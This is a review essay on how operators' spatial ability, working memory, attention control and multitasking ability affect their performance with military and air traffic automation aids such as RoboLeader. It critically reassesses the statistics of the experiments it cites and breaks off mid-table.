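In a 2012 article included in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013), Chen and Barnes report two experiments, one with a perfectly reliable RoboLeader and one with the same error types and reliability levels as in 2011. In both, people with greater spatial ability did better at tasks that required effective scanning. These are probably the 2010 and 2011 experiments again, so there is less evidence than the number of publications suggests. The gunnery research provides separate support. *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*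 reports that spatial ability consistently predicted targeting performance across three experiments.

### A convoy with three levels of help

In those experiments, spatial ability mostly looks like a predictor. The main evidence that it is also a moderator comes from the convoy experiment by Wright, Chen, Barnes and colleagues. Operators rode in one vehicle and supervised two unmanned ones, an aircraft and a ground robot. They had to keep the three vehicles the right distance apart, change the route when obstacles or intelligence reports required it, and spot armed people and vehicles in camera views covering all sides of their own vehicle.

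All 30 participants did this under three conditions. In the manual condition, they had no help. In the semi-autonomous condition, RoboLeader kept the vehicles the right distance apart. In the fully autonomous condition, it also proposed new routes and carried them out once the operator approved. RoboLeader did not help spot threats in any condition.

| Average | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
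|---|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Time spent looking at the map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The eye-tracking figures in the last row help to explain the others. When RoboLeader took over the spacing, people spent half as much time on the map and more on the cameras, and they found more threats. When it also took over route planning, they spent almost no more time on the cameras, which may be why they did not find more threats.

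The researchers then split the participants at the median score on the spatial orientation test. The effect of autonomy on finding threats differed between the two groups of 15 (*F* = 4.03, *p* = .030). High scorers found the most threats in the semi-autonomous condition. Low scorers improved with each increase in autonomy, and in the fully autonomous condition they did about as well as the high scorers.

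The effect on situation awareness also differed between high and low scorers (*p* = .028). Without help, high scorers answered 84.0% of the questions correctly and low scorers 57.4%. Each scenario had only five questions, so the gap was about one and a third questions. With RoboLeader, the low scorers nearly caught up. Both groups must therefore have been fairly close to the overall average of 76 or 77%, which suggests that the high scorers did somewhat worse than without help.

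Scores on the cube comparison test, by contrast, did not interact with autonomy for threats (*p* = .88) or awareness (*p* = .67), and they did not predict overall performance on either. This may be because the job required people to reorient themselves rather than rotate objects in their minds, but the results for the orientation test could also have been due to chance.

### Did full autonomy harm the high scorers?

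At face value, the result for threats is a crossover interaction, which would imply that high scorers should get the semi-autonomous version and low scorers the fully autonomous one. Wright and colleagues suggest adapting automation to the operator's skill. The case for doing so depends on whether the high scorers really got worse when RoboLeader took over the routes.

Wright and colleagues do not report a test of that drop. The significant interaction covers all three conditions, so it could have arisen because high scorers gained more than low scorers from the semi-autonomous version, even if full autonomy did not harm the high scorers.

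In the published averages, detection fell by 1.8 points between the semi-autonomous and fully autonomous conditions. Because the groups were the same size, their changes must add up to a loss of 3.6 points, so if the low scorers gained two points, the high scorers lost about 5.6. Judging by how much people's scores varied between the manual and fully autonomous conditions, a group of 15 would have to lose about seven points for the drop to be statistically significant by itself. The high scorers may really have got worse, but a 5.6-point drop could easily be due to chance.

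The number of tests matters too. Wright and colleagues report six of the 16 possible interactions between a trait and autonomy, and two were significant. At least two would be significant by chance about 3% of the time in six independent tests and 19% of the time in 16. Both figures are approximate because the tests were not independent: the two significant results came from one median split of the same 30 people.

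The drop may have causes other than too much automation. Wright and colleagues counted only threats near the route each person took. People planned their own detours in the semi-autonomous condition but could accept RoboLeader's in the fully autonomous one, so they may have encountered different threats. They also raised more false alarms in the semi-autonomous condition, an average of 3.2 compared with 2.4 in each of the others. The overall difference was not quite significant, but people may have found more threats in that condition partly because they were more willing to click.

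Wright and colleagues suspect that skilled operators disengaged when RoboLeader did too much, but their eye-tracking data give this little support. If operators with high orientation scores had stopped paying attention, one might expect them to make fewer fixations in the fully autonomous condition. But orientation scores had no significant effect on the total number of fixations, alone or in combination with autonomy.

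The finding also lacks an independent replication. Chen, Quinn and colleagues (2013) report in *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* that awareness improved with autonomy among people with low spatial ability but not among those with high ability. Chen, Quinn and colleagues (2013) report in *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments* that spatial ability affected both threat detection and awareness. Both conference papers and a 2018 journal article evidently describe the convoy experiment.

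Some earlier evidence suggests that automation helps people with low spatial ability catch up. In a 2007 experiment, Chen and Terrence found that the gap between high and low scorers seemed narrower when the gunner had a reliable aid. But in the first RoboLeader experiment, the gap in finding bombs tended to widen with automation.

### The claim about attentional control

The tests that Wright and colleagues report do not support another claim in their abstract, that people with high perceived attentional control benefited from increasing autonomy while those with low scores did not. Attentional control did not change the effect of autonomy on workload (*p* = .86), and they report no test of whether it did so for threats or situation awareness.

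The claim seems to rest mainly on pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. As autonomy increased, the pupils of people with high scores shrank, while those of people with low scores stayed about the same. But this interaction was not significant either (*p* = .11), and pupils also respond to brightness and to where a person is looking. There was an interaction for how people looked at one of the rear camera views, but that was one of 14 areas of the screen, and it does not show that anyone did the job better.

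### Searching the video and judging the advice

The correlations between spatial ability and finding targets, even if all of them are solid, do not show that spatial ability helps people to judge an aid's advice. RoboLeader planned routes while the operator searched the video for targets. An operator who spots every insurgent may still approve a route that leads into a blocked street.

Spatial ability could moderate the benefit of automation without affecting how people handle advice. Suppose RoboLeader saves everyone four minutes, and a high scorer on spatial tests finds an extra threat for each minute of watching, while a low scorer needs two minutes. The high scorer then finds four more threats and the low scorer two, even if both approve the same routes.

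Wright and colleagues mention complacency as a possible reason for the high scorers' drop, but they measured how many threats people missed, and RoboLeader was never supposed to find threats. The high scorers may have been bored, which is different from trusting bad advice. The experiment varied how much RoboLeader did, not how often it was wrong, so it could not show who would catch its mistakes.

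Route editing with an unreliable RoboLeader comes closer, and spatial ability did predict it. But people could score well by rejecting bad proposals, noticing obstacles that RoboLeader had missed, or just being quick with the map. The gunnery experiment is also relevant because the aid's alerts were about the targets themselves. Spatial ability predicted how many targets people found, but perceived attentional control was the only trait the researchers linked to the type of error. In the targeting experiments on working memory, by contrast, researchers scored people separately on the occasions when the advice was wrong.

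### Marking victims on a map

Chien and colleagues looked more directly at how people match a camera view to a map. Their participants used robots to search a simulated office building for disaster victims. The robots planned their own paths and built a map with laser scanners. When a victim appeared on video, the operator had to find the robot on the map, work out which way it was facing, and mark the victim's position.

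In the first experiment, 30 pairs of people each controlled 24 robots. Higher scores on the perspective-taking test correlated with fewer deleted marks (*r* = −.37), lower workload (*r* = −.36) and smaller errors in position (*r* = −.32), although the last correlation was not significant (*p* = .09).

The second experiment had 30 people control 12 robots, once with live video and once with an added queue of still images. The queue reduced false marks from 2.3 to 1.2 per session and missed victims from 9.3 to 7.5. Most errors were duplicate marks or confusions of left with right or front with back, as one would expect from people who have trouble reorienting themselves. This pattern of errors is better evidence of why spatial ability matters than a correlation with the number of targets found, which could also reflect fast scanning.

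Chien and colleagues claim in their abstract that the image queue especially helped people with low spatial ability. But they report only that spatial scores correlated −.41 with false marks with live video and −.35 with the queue. These correlations are almost the same, although the first was significant and the second narrowly missed significance. They also say that accuracy improved with the queue for both high and low scorers, which is a reason to give it to everyone.

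These operators were using the skill needed to check a proposed route against a camera view, although they also were not judging an aid's recommendations. To test whether this skill protects people from bad advice, researchers could have RoboLeader occasionally propose a route through a street that one of the cameras shows to be blocked, and record who approves it. On half the trials, they could turn the map to face the same way as that camera. If low scorers caught as many bad routes as high scorers on those trials, the remedy would be a better map, although it could match only one robot's camera at a time.

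## Is it working memory or attention control?

In the experiments on working memory, someone with a low span might follow wrong advice because they forgot a reading that contradicted it, or because their attention wandered before they compared the readings. A span score can't separate these explanations, because people need both memory and concentration to do well on the test. There is a similar uncertainty when a supervisor approves a robot's route into a blocked street. They may have failed to match the camera view to the map, or may never have looked at that camera.

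In *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors*, Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023) argue that this makes correlations with span hard to interpret, and that attention control may explain them better. They are partly reconsidering their own work, since Pak and McLaughlin helped run the targeting experiments with cadets and older adults, and Engle's laboratory distributes the span tests.

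### What a high span might mean

People taking the operation span test have to remember letters while switching their attention to sums and back, and keep letters from earlier trials out of their answers. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) use this test to argue that span scores reflect control of attention more than the number of items a person can hold in memory. If attention control and memory capacity both contribute to the score, either could produce a correlation between span and success with a decision aid, so the correlation alone doesn't show that operators are running out of memory.

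Some of the evidence for attention control comes from tasks with almost nothing to remember. In one that Lee and Engle describe, people listen to one stream of speech and ignore another that at some point includes their own name. People with low spans notice the name more often, apparently because they are worse at shutting out the ignored speech. When the task is to monitor both streams, people with high spans notice it more often. A larger memory store would not explain this reversal.

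Other evidence comes from large studies in which people take several tests of each ability and researchers correlate the common factors behind them. *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks* (Draheim, Pak and colleagues, 2022) describes one such study of 396 people. Working memory capacity and fluid intelligence were no longer significantly related once the analysis accounted for what both shared with attention control. This result held for several combinations of attention tests scored by accuracy, but not in models with tests scored by reaction time. Unreliable reaction-time scores could well explain the difference, but the conclusion still depends on which tests the researchers trust.

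Draheim and colleagues accept that storage may matter more in some cases, such as learning associations over a long period. Learning when a particular aid tends to be wrong could be one of them.

In their 2026 review, Lee and Engle extend the argument to six areas of research, from perception to psychiatric disorders. They describe working memory capacity as partly an expression of attention control and allow that storage may explain some of the rest. They also distinguish maintenance, which keeps a goal or information available despite distraction, from disengagement, which drops information that is no longer useful. In their view, span tests depend mostly on maintenance and reasoning tests more on disengagement.

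That distinction could matter for automated aids. A student in the space capsule experiment needed maintenance to remember to check the diagnosis while recording carbon dioxide levels. Giving up the diagnosis when a reading contradicted it sounds more like disengagement, as does turning from a failed autopilot to deal with a failed engine. If so, a span test may be a poor way to identify people who look at all the evidence and still follow wrong advice. This is a guess, but it would fit the results for older adults in the targeting task, who did badly with wrong advice whatever their working memory.

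### Testing attention by performance

The best-known attention test is the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears on the screen and the person names the colour of its letters. This is easy when the word "blue" appears in blue letters but harder when the letters are red, because most adults read automatically and have to resist answering "blue". Researchers traditionally subtract a person's average reaction time on the easy trials from their average on the hard ones, and treat a small difference as a sign of good attention control.

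The subtraction is meant to remove differences in general speed, but it also removes most of what the two averages measure reliably. Suppose one person takes 700 milliseconds on easy trials and 800 on hard ones, while another takes 900 and 1,010. They differ by about 200 milliseconds on both kinds of trial, but their difference scores are 100 and 110. Ordinary trial-to-trial variation could easily reverse a gap of 10 milliseconds.

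Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023) report in *Nature and measurement of attention control* that, in their laboratory, the easy and hard averages typically each have a reliability of about .90 and correlate about .80. The difference between them therefore has a reliability of (.90 − .80) / (1 − .80), or .50. With reliabilities of .80 instead of .90, the difference would have a reliability of zero. Burgoyne and colleagues write that at .50 only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects the ability of interest. That overstates the problem, since a reliability of .50 is poor but means that about half the variation is consistent.

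The Stroop task became popular partly because nearly everyone is slower when the word and its ink color conflict. That consistency makes it dependable for experiments on how attention works in general, but less suited to measuring individual differences, which requires scores that vary between people.

Newer tests avoid the subtraction. In Stroop Squared, a trial might show the word "red" in blue letters above two options, the word "blue" in red letters and the word "red" in blue letters. According to *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*, the right option is the one whose meaning matches the colour of the top word. The answer here is "blue", and to find it the person has to ignore the top word's meaning and the options' colours. They have 90 seconds to earn as many points as possible over a series of trials. Two companion tests, Flanker Squared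 and Simon Squared, use arrows to create similar conflicts.

The antisaccade task scores accuracy instead of speed. An asterisk flickers on one side of the screen, and the person has to look immediately to the other side, where a letter appears briefly. Someone who gives in to the urge to look at the asterisk will probably miss the letter.

| Attention test | Correlation between scores on two occasions |
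|---|---|
| Classic flanker task | .23 |
| Classic Stroop task | .46 |
| Flanker task with an adjustable time limit | .54 |
| Stroop task with an adjustable time limit | .67 |
| Three Squared tests, average | .67 |
| Antisaccade | .73 |

The Squared tests also have an average internal consistency of .95. Their consistency over time is weaker, and lower than the .83 that the developers of automated operation span reported. The intervals between sessions differed, so these comparisons are rough, but the new attention tests are not clearly more reliable than the span test they might replace. Their main practical advantages are that all three take about ten minutes in total and, according to Pak and colleagues, may depend less on cultural background.

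Avoiding the subtraction also has a drawback, because a person who reads, decides and clicks quickly will earn more points on Stroop Squared even if they are no better than average at resisting distraction. The old difference score was meant to remove that advantage, though it was unreliable.

### Attention and automated aids

Much of this research involves no automation. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) comes closer. In this experiment, ninety-six people monitored several automated displays, which were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when the workload was high.

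Attention has an obvious role in the difference between misses and false alarms because, as with RoboLeader, nothing prompts the operator to look when the automation misses something. Eye tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally among the displays, although one was wrong six times as often as another. They were about equally good at catching failures on each. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people by default trust or distrust such a system as a whole. An operator who noticed which display was least reliable, remembered it, and kept checking it would presumably do better, but that would take memory as well as attention.

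*Paying Attention to Trust* credits this research with early evidence of a link between attention control and performance. However, Foroughi and colleagues' main findings concern the average participant. They show more clearly where supervisors need to direct their attention than which supervisors are good at doing so.

Textor, who ran the taxi experiment, compared the two abilities directly in two doctoral studies completed in 2023. In the first, scores were related to accuracy with information automation but not with decision automation, the higher degree of automation, because low scorers gained more from it than high scorers did. Which ability these scores measured is not entirely clear, because Textor attributes the relation to working memory in one sentence of the abstract and explains it by attention control in the next. The study was designed to examine attention control, so the scores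 probably measured that.

If so, attention control is a moderator. People who find it hard to concentrate may struggle to search a list of distances and gain a lot from an aid that picks out the best option. Jipp and Ackerman found the opposite, that people with low ability suffered as automation increased, perhaps because air traffic control is the more complex job. Textor's result is a reason to give low scorers decision automation, but it would be a reason to give high scorers something else only if they did better with information automation.

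In most conditions of the second study, attention control predicted accuracy beyond what working memory predicted. Textor tested this with hierarchical regression, in which researchers first predict accuracy from one trait and then see whether adding another improves the prediction. The result is the most direct evidence that attention control deserves more emphasis in research on automation, but the method can favour whichever trait the researchers measured better.

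Attention control can seem to explain far more than working memory even when the tests of both reflect the same ability, if the attention tests measure it better. Suppose only one ability matters and it correlates .50 with accuracy. A span test correlates .60 with that ability, and a set of attention tests correlates .85 with it. Span alone would explain 9% of the variation in accuracy, and adding the attention tests would raise this to 19%. If the attention tests were entered first, they would explain 18%, and span would add only one percentage point. A fair comparison therefore needs several good tests of each trait and should enter each trait first in turn.

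The evidence on trust is more exploratory. *Paying Attention to Trust* reports that attention control correlated with people's general propensity to trust automation and with negative attitudes to robots. Neither attitude shows how someone will respond to a particular aid after it makes a mistake. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) found that people with lower attentional control preferred more automation. That would fit with Textor's first study, in which such people gained more from automation, but people may also prefer more help than is good for them.

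### The case for memory

The largest challenge to Pak and colleagues' position comes from research on multitasking, which resembles supervising an aid while doing other tasks. In 2016, Thomas Redick and colleagues gave 534 young adults tests of working memory, attention control and fluid intelligence, along with several complex multitasking simulations. Working memory and fluid intelligence explained more of the variation in multitasking performance than attention control did.

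Lee and Engle emphasise a different result from the same study. Redick and colleagues found that two components of working memory, capacity (roughly how much a person can hold in mind at once) and attention control, fully accounted for its relation to multitasking. This supports the view that span scores reflect attention, but it also suggests that storage matters, which is harder to reconcile with replacing working memory by attention control.

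Redick and colleagues ran their study before the newer attention tests were available, so poor measurement may have led them to underestimate attention control. When Burgoyne and colleagues used the Squared tests, the common factor behind them accounted for 75% of the variation in multitasking ability, which corresponds to a very high correlation of about .87.

This correlation, though, is between two statistical estimates with measurement error removed, not between actual scores. The Squared tests correlated about .70 on average with their common factor, so a typical one would correlate only about .61 even with a perfect measure of multitasking. Some of the relation may also reflect general speed, since people who respond quickly can do more in both a timed multitasking simulation and a timed attention test. Neither this result nor Redick's shows who resists an aid's wrong advice.

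### Is attention control one ability?

Older attention tests often correlate only weakly with one another, so some researchers have concluded that they don't measure a common ability. Burgoyne and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to unreliable scores, and their results support them to some extent. The factor behind the Squared tests correlated .81 with a factor behind attention tests in other formats, so it reflects more than skill at one kind of puzzle.

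Even so, attention may involve several abilities. *Working Memory Capacity Depends on Attention Control, but Not Selective Attention* separates the ability to stay focused on a goal and control responses (attention control) from the ability to filter out irrelevant information (selective attention). Only attention control explained differences in working memory capacity. Lee and Engle, by contrast, treat resistance to irrelevant information as a central part of attention control. An operator might be good at ignoring clutter on a map but bad at remembering to look at the map, and a single attention score would hide this difference.

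The boundary between attention control and memory is also unclear. In one of the four tests that Engle's laboratory considered its best before developing the Squared tests, people see red and blue rectangles and must memorise only those of one colour. After a delay, they say whether one of these has changed its orientation. This takes memory as well as the attention needed to ignore the other colour, and Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers still regard it as a memory test. Researchers who count it as a test of attention control should expect attention control to correlate with span.

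Lee and Engle's reading of the evidence raises the same difficulty. They cite Himi and colleagues' review of 43 studies, in which working memory contributed less to multitasking once the analyses included updating (replacing old information in mind with new) and relational integration (combining several pieces of information). Lee and Engle count these as forms of control, but a sceptic could just as reasonably call them working memory, since a person can't combine pieces of information without holding them in mind. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology.

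### Speed or general reasoning

Some researchers think tests like the Stroop task mainly measure how fast people take in the information they need for a decision. Burgoyne and colleagues reply that this speed depends on attention, because people take in information more slowly when they do a second task at the same time. But a second task could slow everyone down even if differences in attention don't explain why some people are slower than others to begin with.

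General reasoning ability could also explain success with an aid. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so almost any ability can predict success with an aid if researchers measure only that ability. Lee and Engle report that the correlation between working memory capacity and fluid intelligence fell from .63 to .40 when Burgoyne and colleagues adjusted for attention control. This suggests that attention control explains part of the relation but leaves much of it unexplained.

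If attention control correlated .62 with both working memory and fluid intelligence, controlling for it would produce this fall from .63 to .40. Controlling for fluid intelligence instead would reduce the correlation between attention control and working memory from .62 to .38. The same three correlations could therefore support an equally convincing argument that fluid intelligence is the underlying cause.

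There may also be no single cause. Burgoyne (2022) discusses process overlap theory, which holds that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, some general and some specific to each kind of task. A chapter published by the National Academies in 2015 leaves open whether reasoning, working memory and related abilities depend on one mechanism or several closely connected ones. More recent tests measure better, but correlations among the tests still can't show which ability causes the others.

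Studies of automation should at least include a good test of reasoning. Attention control may predict who catches an aid's errors only because people with better attention also reason better. If so, a ten-minute attention test might still be a convenient way to identify those people, but its results would be a poor guide to redesigning the display.

### What a designer would do differently

If people with low spans make more mistakes in the space capsule experiment, the remedy depends on whether the problem is memory or attention. For a memory problem, the obvious remedy is to leave each reading on the screen. For an attention problem, a designer might remove the carbon dioxide log during an alarm, or add an alert that prompts the student to check the diagnosis.

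Researchers could learn more by testing these remedies than by correlating more test scores. They could keep the readings visible for half the students, and remove the carbon dioxide log and the icon for half of each group. If visible readings mainly helped students who were poor at storing information, and removing the other jobs mainly helped those with poor attention control, the distinction would be useful for design. The results might be less clear, though, because visible readings both reduce what a student has to remember and make it easier to resume the task after attending to the log.

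Unlike the other remedies, alerts can't help when the aid fails to detect an event, and these misses are the failures that Foroughi and colleagues' participants overlooked most. A regular reminder to inspect the raw data could help, but it would be another interruption, and Saqer's chime and flicker did not make people look at the message window more. Fewer competing tasks would give the operator time to look without a reminder.

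Keeping the readings visible is cheap and could help people with either weak working memory or weak attention control, so designers needn't wait for psychologists to settle the dispute. Knowing the cause matters more when a remedy is expensive, such as hiring a second person to take over the log.

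## Fitting the automation to the operator

Leaving old readings on the screen could help many operators without anyone taking a test. Some researchers propose going further and fitting the automation to each person. An organisation could measure operators' abilities and give them different aids, let them choose how much help they want, or install a system that adjusts its help as they work.

Giving operators different aids makes sense only if there is a crossover, meaning that some operators do better with one aid and others do better with another. The best candidate so far is the interaction between spatial orientation and autonomy in the convoy experiment, which may be due to chance. Letting operators choose their aid, or adjusting it automatically, could be worthwhile even if all operators had the same needs, as long as those needs changed during the job.

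### An aid for people who struggle to multitask

Most researchers in this field have taken an existing aid and looked for abilities that predict who benefits from it. Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues started with an ability, multitasking, and studied automation meant to make multitasking easier. They expected the benefit of the automation to depend on how well people could multitask. Starting with the ability is a better way to find out why it matters, because the researchers have to predict where it will make a difference.

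They scored multitasking ability as what people's performance on paired tasks had in common. If only one of the tasks involves numbers, being good with numbers should have little effect on the score, because it doesn't help with the other task. The method can't remove the effects of abilities that help with both tasks, such as quick reactions or good reasoning. The score may also largely reflect attention control, which was very closely related to multitasking ability in Burgoyne and colleagues' research.

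Participants controlled simulated air traffic by hand or with automation. They accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off aircraft leaving it, and watched for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. In the 2019 results, multitasking ability changed the automation's effect on acceptances and handoffs. The automation did not improve conflict detection or situation awareness. Multitasking ability predicted performance on both but did not change the automation's effect on either.

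Multitasking ability therefore moderated the effect of automation on the routine jobs, but it only predicted performance at detecting conflicts. Detecting conflicts matters most for safety because a missed conflict can end in a collision, whereas a late handoff is usually a nuisance. There was no sign that help with the routine jobs left people more attention for conflicts, although RoboLeader gave people more time to look for threats.

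Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues concluded that the army could benefit from matching automation to people's multitasking ability. An interaction between automation and multitasking ability isn't enough to justify that. Suppose good multitaskers take four seconds to accept an aircraft by hand and three with automation, while poor multitaskers take nine seconds by hand and four with automation. The automation saves poor multitaskers five seconds and good ones only one, but both groups are faster with it, so everyone should have it. This pattern could arise just because nobody can accept an aircraft in much less than three seconds, which leaves good multitaskers little room to improve.

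The researchers also suggest that capable operators may not need automation. That could be a reason not to develop it for a team of excellent multitaskers. But once the software exists, giving it to one more person costs little, so there is no reason to withhold it unless it makes that person worse at something.

Greenwell-Barnden (2023) took up the same idea with a low degree of automation in *Less is More*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Western Australia. The aim was to see whether a profile of someone's multitasking ability can predict their performance, workload and situation awareness when the automation assists that ability. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) extends the question to imperfect automation, and to whether the ability changes the drawbacks of supervising it as well as the benefits.

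Poor multitaskers could be like the low-span operators in the first invented example. Those operators gained more from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice, but they were still better off with an aid that was right 80% of the time.

### When an explanation is a burden

Designers can also try to help operators judge an aid's advice by making the aid more transparent, which means displaying the reasons for its recommendations, how certain they are or what outcomes are predicted. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention control affects how much people gain from this information.

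Participants in a simulation decided which uninhabited vehicle to send on each mission, with advice from an aid that had no, medium or high transparency. They used the advice accurately if they accepted it when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Transparency improved accuracy among people with higher attention control but did not help those with lower attention control.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on transparency, describes a similar task in which people compared vehicles by travel time to an area, search time and fuel use. In an invented mission of this kind, an explanation can contain everything the operator needs and still be hard to use.

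| Invented mission | Travel time | Search time | Fuel left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 6 minutes | 14 minutes | 35% |
| Vehicle B | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | 15% |
| Vehicle C | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 30% |

Suppose the operator has to send the vehicle that will finish soonest with at least 20% of its fuel left. The aid recommends B, which would finish in 17 minutes but with too little fuel. The right choice is C, which would take 19 minutes.

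Without an explanation, the operator has to find the figures elsewhere or trust the aid. If the aid displays all nine figures, the operator can catch the mistake, but only by remembering the fuel rule, adding up the times, ruling out B and comparing A with C. A radio call partway through could force them to start again. An operator who gives up halfway may have learned only that B is the fastest, which makes the wrong advice look better supported than it did without the explanation.

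Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) that more transparency usually improves accuracy but can also make people more inclined to agree with the aid. When they pooled their group's results from this kind of task, higher transparency on average improved accuracy, sped up decisions and reduced perceived workload. An explanation can evidently also save work, probably because people no longer have to look things up.

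Those averages could hide a minority who find the extra information hard to use, or Gegoff and colleagues' low scorers may have ignored it. If they tried to use the explanation and failed, a simpler one might help, but if they ignored it, they might need training in when to look at it. Recording where people looked and for how long would help to show which happened.

Attention control moderated the effect of transparency in this experiment, without a crossover interaction. Low scorers did not benefit from transparency, but the result does not show that it harmed them, so a designer could still give everyone the transparent display. To justify giving low scorers a plainer one, the designer would need evidence that transparency made them less accurate, slower or more overloaded.

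In Textor's first study, low scorers gained more than high scorers from a higher degree of automation. This is compatible with the result on explanations, because a recommendation takes work away from the operator, while an explanation gives them more to read. Nobody has shown that low scorers do better without the explanation, so the two results don't establish that low scorers should get recommendations alone and high scorers should get explanations too.

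### Letting operators choose

If some people find explanations a burden, one solution is to let them decide when to see one. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two studies using the vehicle task, with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Each participant used a low-transparency display, a high-transparency display and one that let them choose.

When people had the choice, they chose higher transparency on 41% of missions. They chose it more often for missions they found difficult, but no more often when the decision was riskier, even though mistakes would matter most there.

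Having the choice did not improve accuracy compared with either fixed display. High transparency also did not improve accuracy in these studies, though it made decisions faster. Choice could therefore have helped only if explanations improved accuracy on some missions and reduced it on others, and people could tell which.

Gegoff and colleagues' finding might help explain why high transparency had no effect on accuracy. If people with good attention control gain six percentage points from high transparency and the rest gain nothing, an evenly split group will gain only three points on average. A study could easily miss a gain that small, especially if fewer than half of its participants had good attention control. This is speculative. Tatasciore and colleagues' main comparison was between displays, not between people with different abilities, so it provides no evidence of a crossover.

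Thropp and colleagues gave 303 students a questionnaire on attentional control and selected 18 with low scores and 18 with high scores to compare in their first experiment. Lines flashed on a screen and tones sounded in earphones, and the students had to pick out the shorter ones. An automated aid did the same task and was right 90% of the time. The students could work without the aid, answer first and then see its answer, or let its answer stand unless they vetoed it within three seconds. They could also combine the last two arrangements, but few spent much time doing so.

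The evidence that people with lower attentional control prefer more automation is modest. Asked about a hypothetical task, low scorers wanted the computer to do 68% of the work on average, and high scorers 62%. In the experiment itself, low scorers spent 44% of their time letting the aid answer first, compared with 29% for high scorers, but the interaction between attentional control and the chosen level of automation was not significant.

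A second experiment showed more clearly what people needed. Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 other students from the same pool to one of two conditions instead of letting them choose. Half of the low scorers and half of the high scorers had to answer before the aid did, while the others could only veto its answers. The researchers measured sensitivity (*d*′), which is how well someone distinguishes targets from everything else. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve.

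The students who could only veto averaged 2.27, while those who answered first averaged 1.77 after seeing the aid's answers. Attentional control did not significantly change this difference. The best estimate is therefore that students with high and low attentional control both did better with more automation, although the high scorers had tended to want less of it in the first experiment. With only eight people in each combination of attentional control and automation, the experiment could have missed a moderate interaction, but it does not support giving the two groups different aids.

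An even simpler policy, never vetoing the aid, would have worked better for the average student. An aid that catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 10% of the other stimuli has a sensitivity of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. Anyone who never vetoed it would have got that score, so the students' vetoes did more harm than good overall. They probably did most of the harm on the lines, which people found much harder to judge than the tones. In many real jobs, a veto is more valuable because the operator has information that the aid lacks.

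Thropp and colleagues also concluded that people performed better without a choice of automation level, but the comparison is weak. People with a choice took part in the first experiment, and people without one took part in the second. The overall averages for the first experiment include answers that people gave before seeing the aid's, while those for the second include only final answers. That difference alone would make the group without a choice look better. Having a choice could still plausibly hurt performance, because someone who is already busy has to notice that they need help and then change the setting.

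### Adjusting the help during the job

A system that adjusts itself would spare operators that decision. It could also serve people with different abilities without testing them. If someone with a poor memory became overloaded sooner than their colleagues, the system would help them sooner. But it would need a reliable sign that a person was about to have trouble.

*Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024) describes an experiment in simulated air traffic control. Participants accepted and handed off aircraft while an imperfect aid detected and resolved conflicts, and they had to step in when the aid missed one. They periodically rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation, and the researchers tested whether changes in a person's ratings predicted how that person handled later failures.

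People responded more slowly to a subsequent failure when their trust rose above their own average, but only if that average was at least as high as the group's. If the group's average is 60 out of 100, a rating of 75 from someone who usually gives 65 is a warning sign, but a rating of 50 from someone who usually gives 40 is not. A system that learned each person's usual level would do better than one that applied the same fixed threshold to everyone.

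Workload ratings did not predict how people responded to failures, which is a problem for designers who want to use workload to decide when the system should take over. Fatigue did, but in an unexpected direction. Among people less tired than average, a rise in fatigue was followed by faster responses. Perhaps their fatigue rose because they had been watching the traffic closely. A system that took over whenever their fatigue rose would have done so when they were relatively well prepared for a failure.

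These results show that a person's state can help predict their performance, but not that changing the automation in response would improve it. The researchers did not compare forms of automation, so they could not test whether the best form depends on a person's state. Asking real controllers for repeated ratings would also interrupt their work. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, examined a steadier predictor, people's skill at detecting conflicts by hand.

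Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested a system that adjusted automation to the operator's workload, which it estimated throughout. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four jobs at once: turning off warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. When the workload estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected the job whose automation should reduce workload most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the system selected a job to return to the aviator. The automation was imperfect, with a target score of 80% on three jobs and 85% on the other.

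The system estimated workload from a model of how demanding each combination of tasks should be, not from the aviator's heart rate, eye movements or answers. Two aviators facing the same combination would therefore get the same estimate, even if one was struggling and the other was bored. The researchers chose this method because physiological signals are noisy and differ between people. It allowed them to study how to transfer control, but their system adapted to the situation rather than to the individual.

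They varied two features of the system, its display and its handoffs. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits, while the opaque one had only the switches for the automation. In voluntary handoffs, the system suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to make it, while in forced handoffs the system made the change itself. Each aviator worked with all four combinations. The table gives some of the averages. Higher scores mean better performance in every row except the first.

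| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
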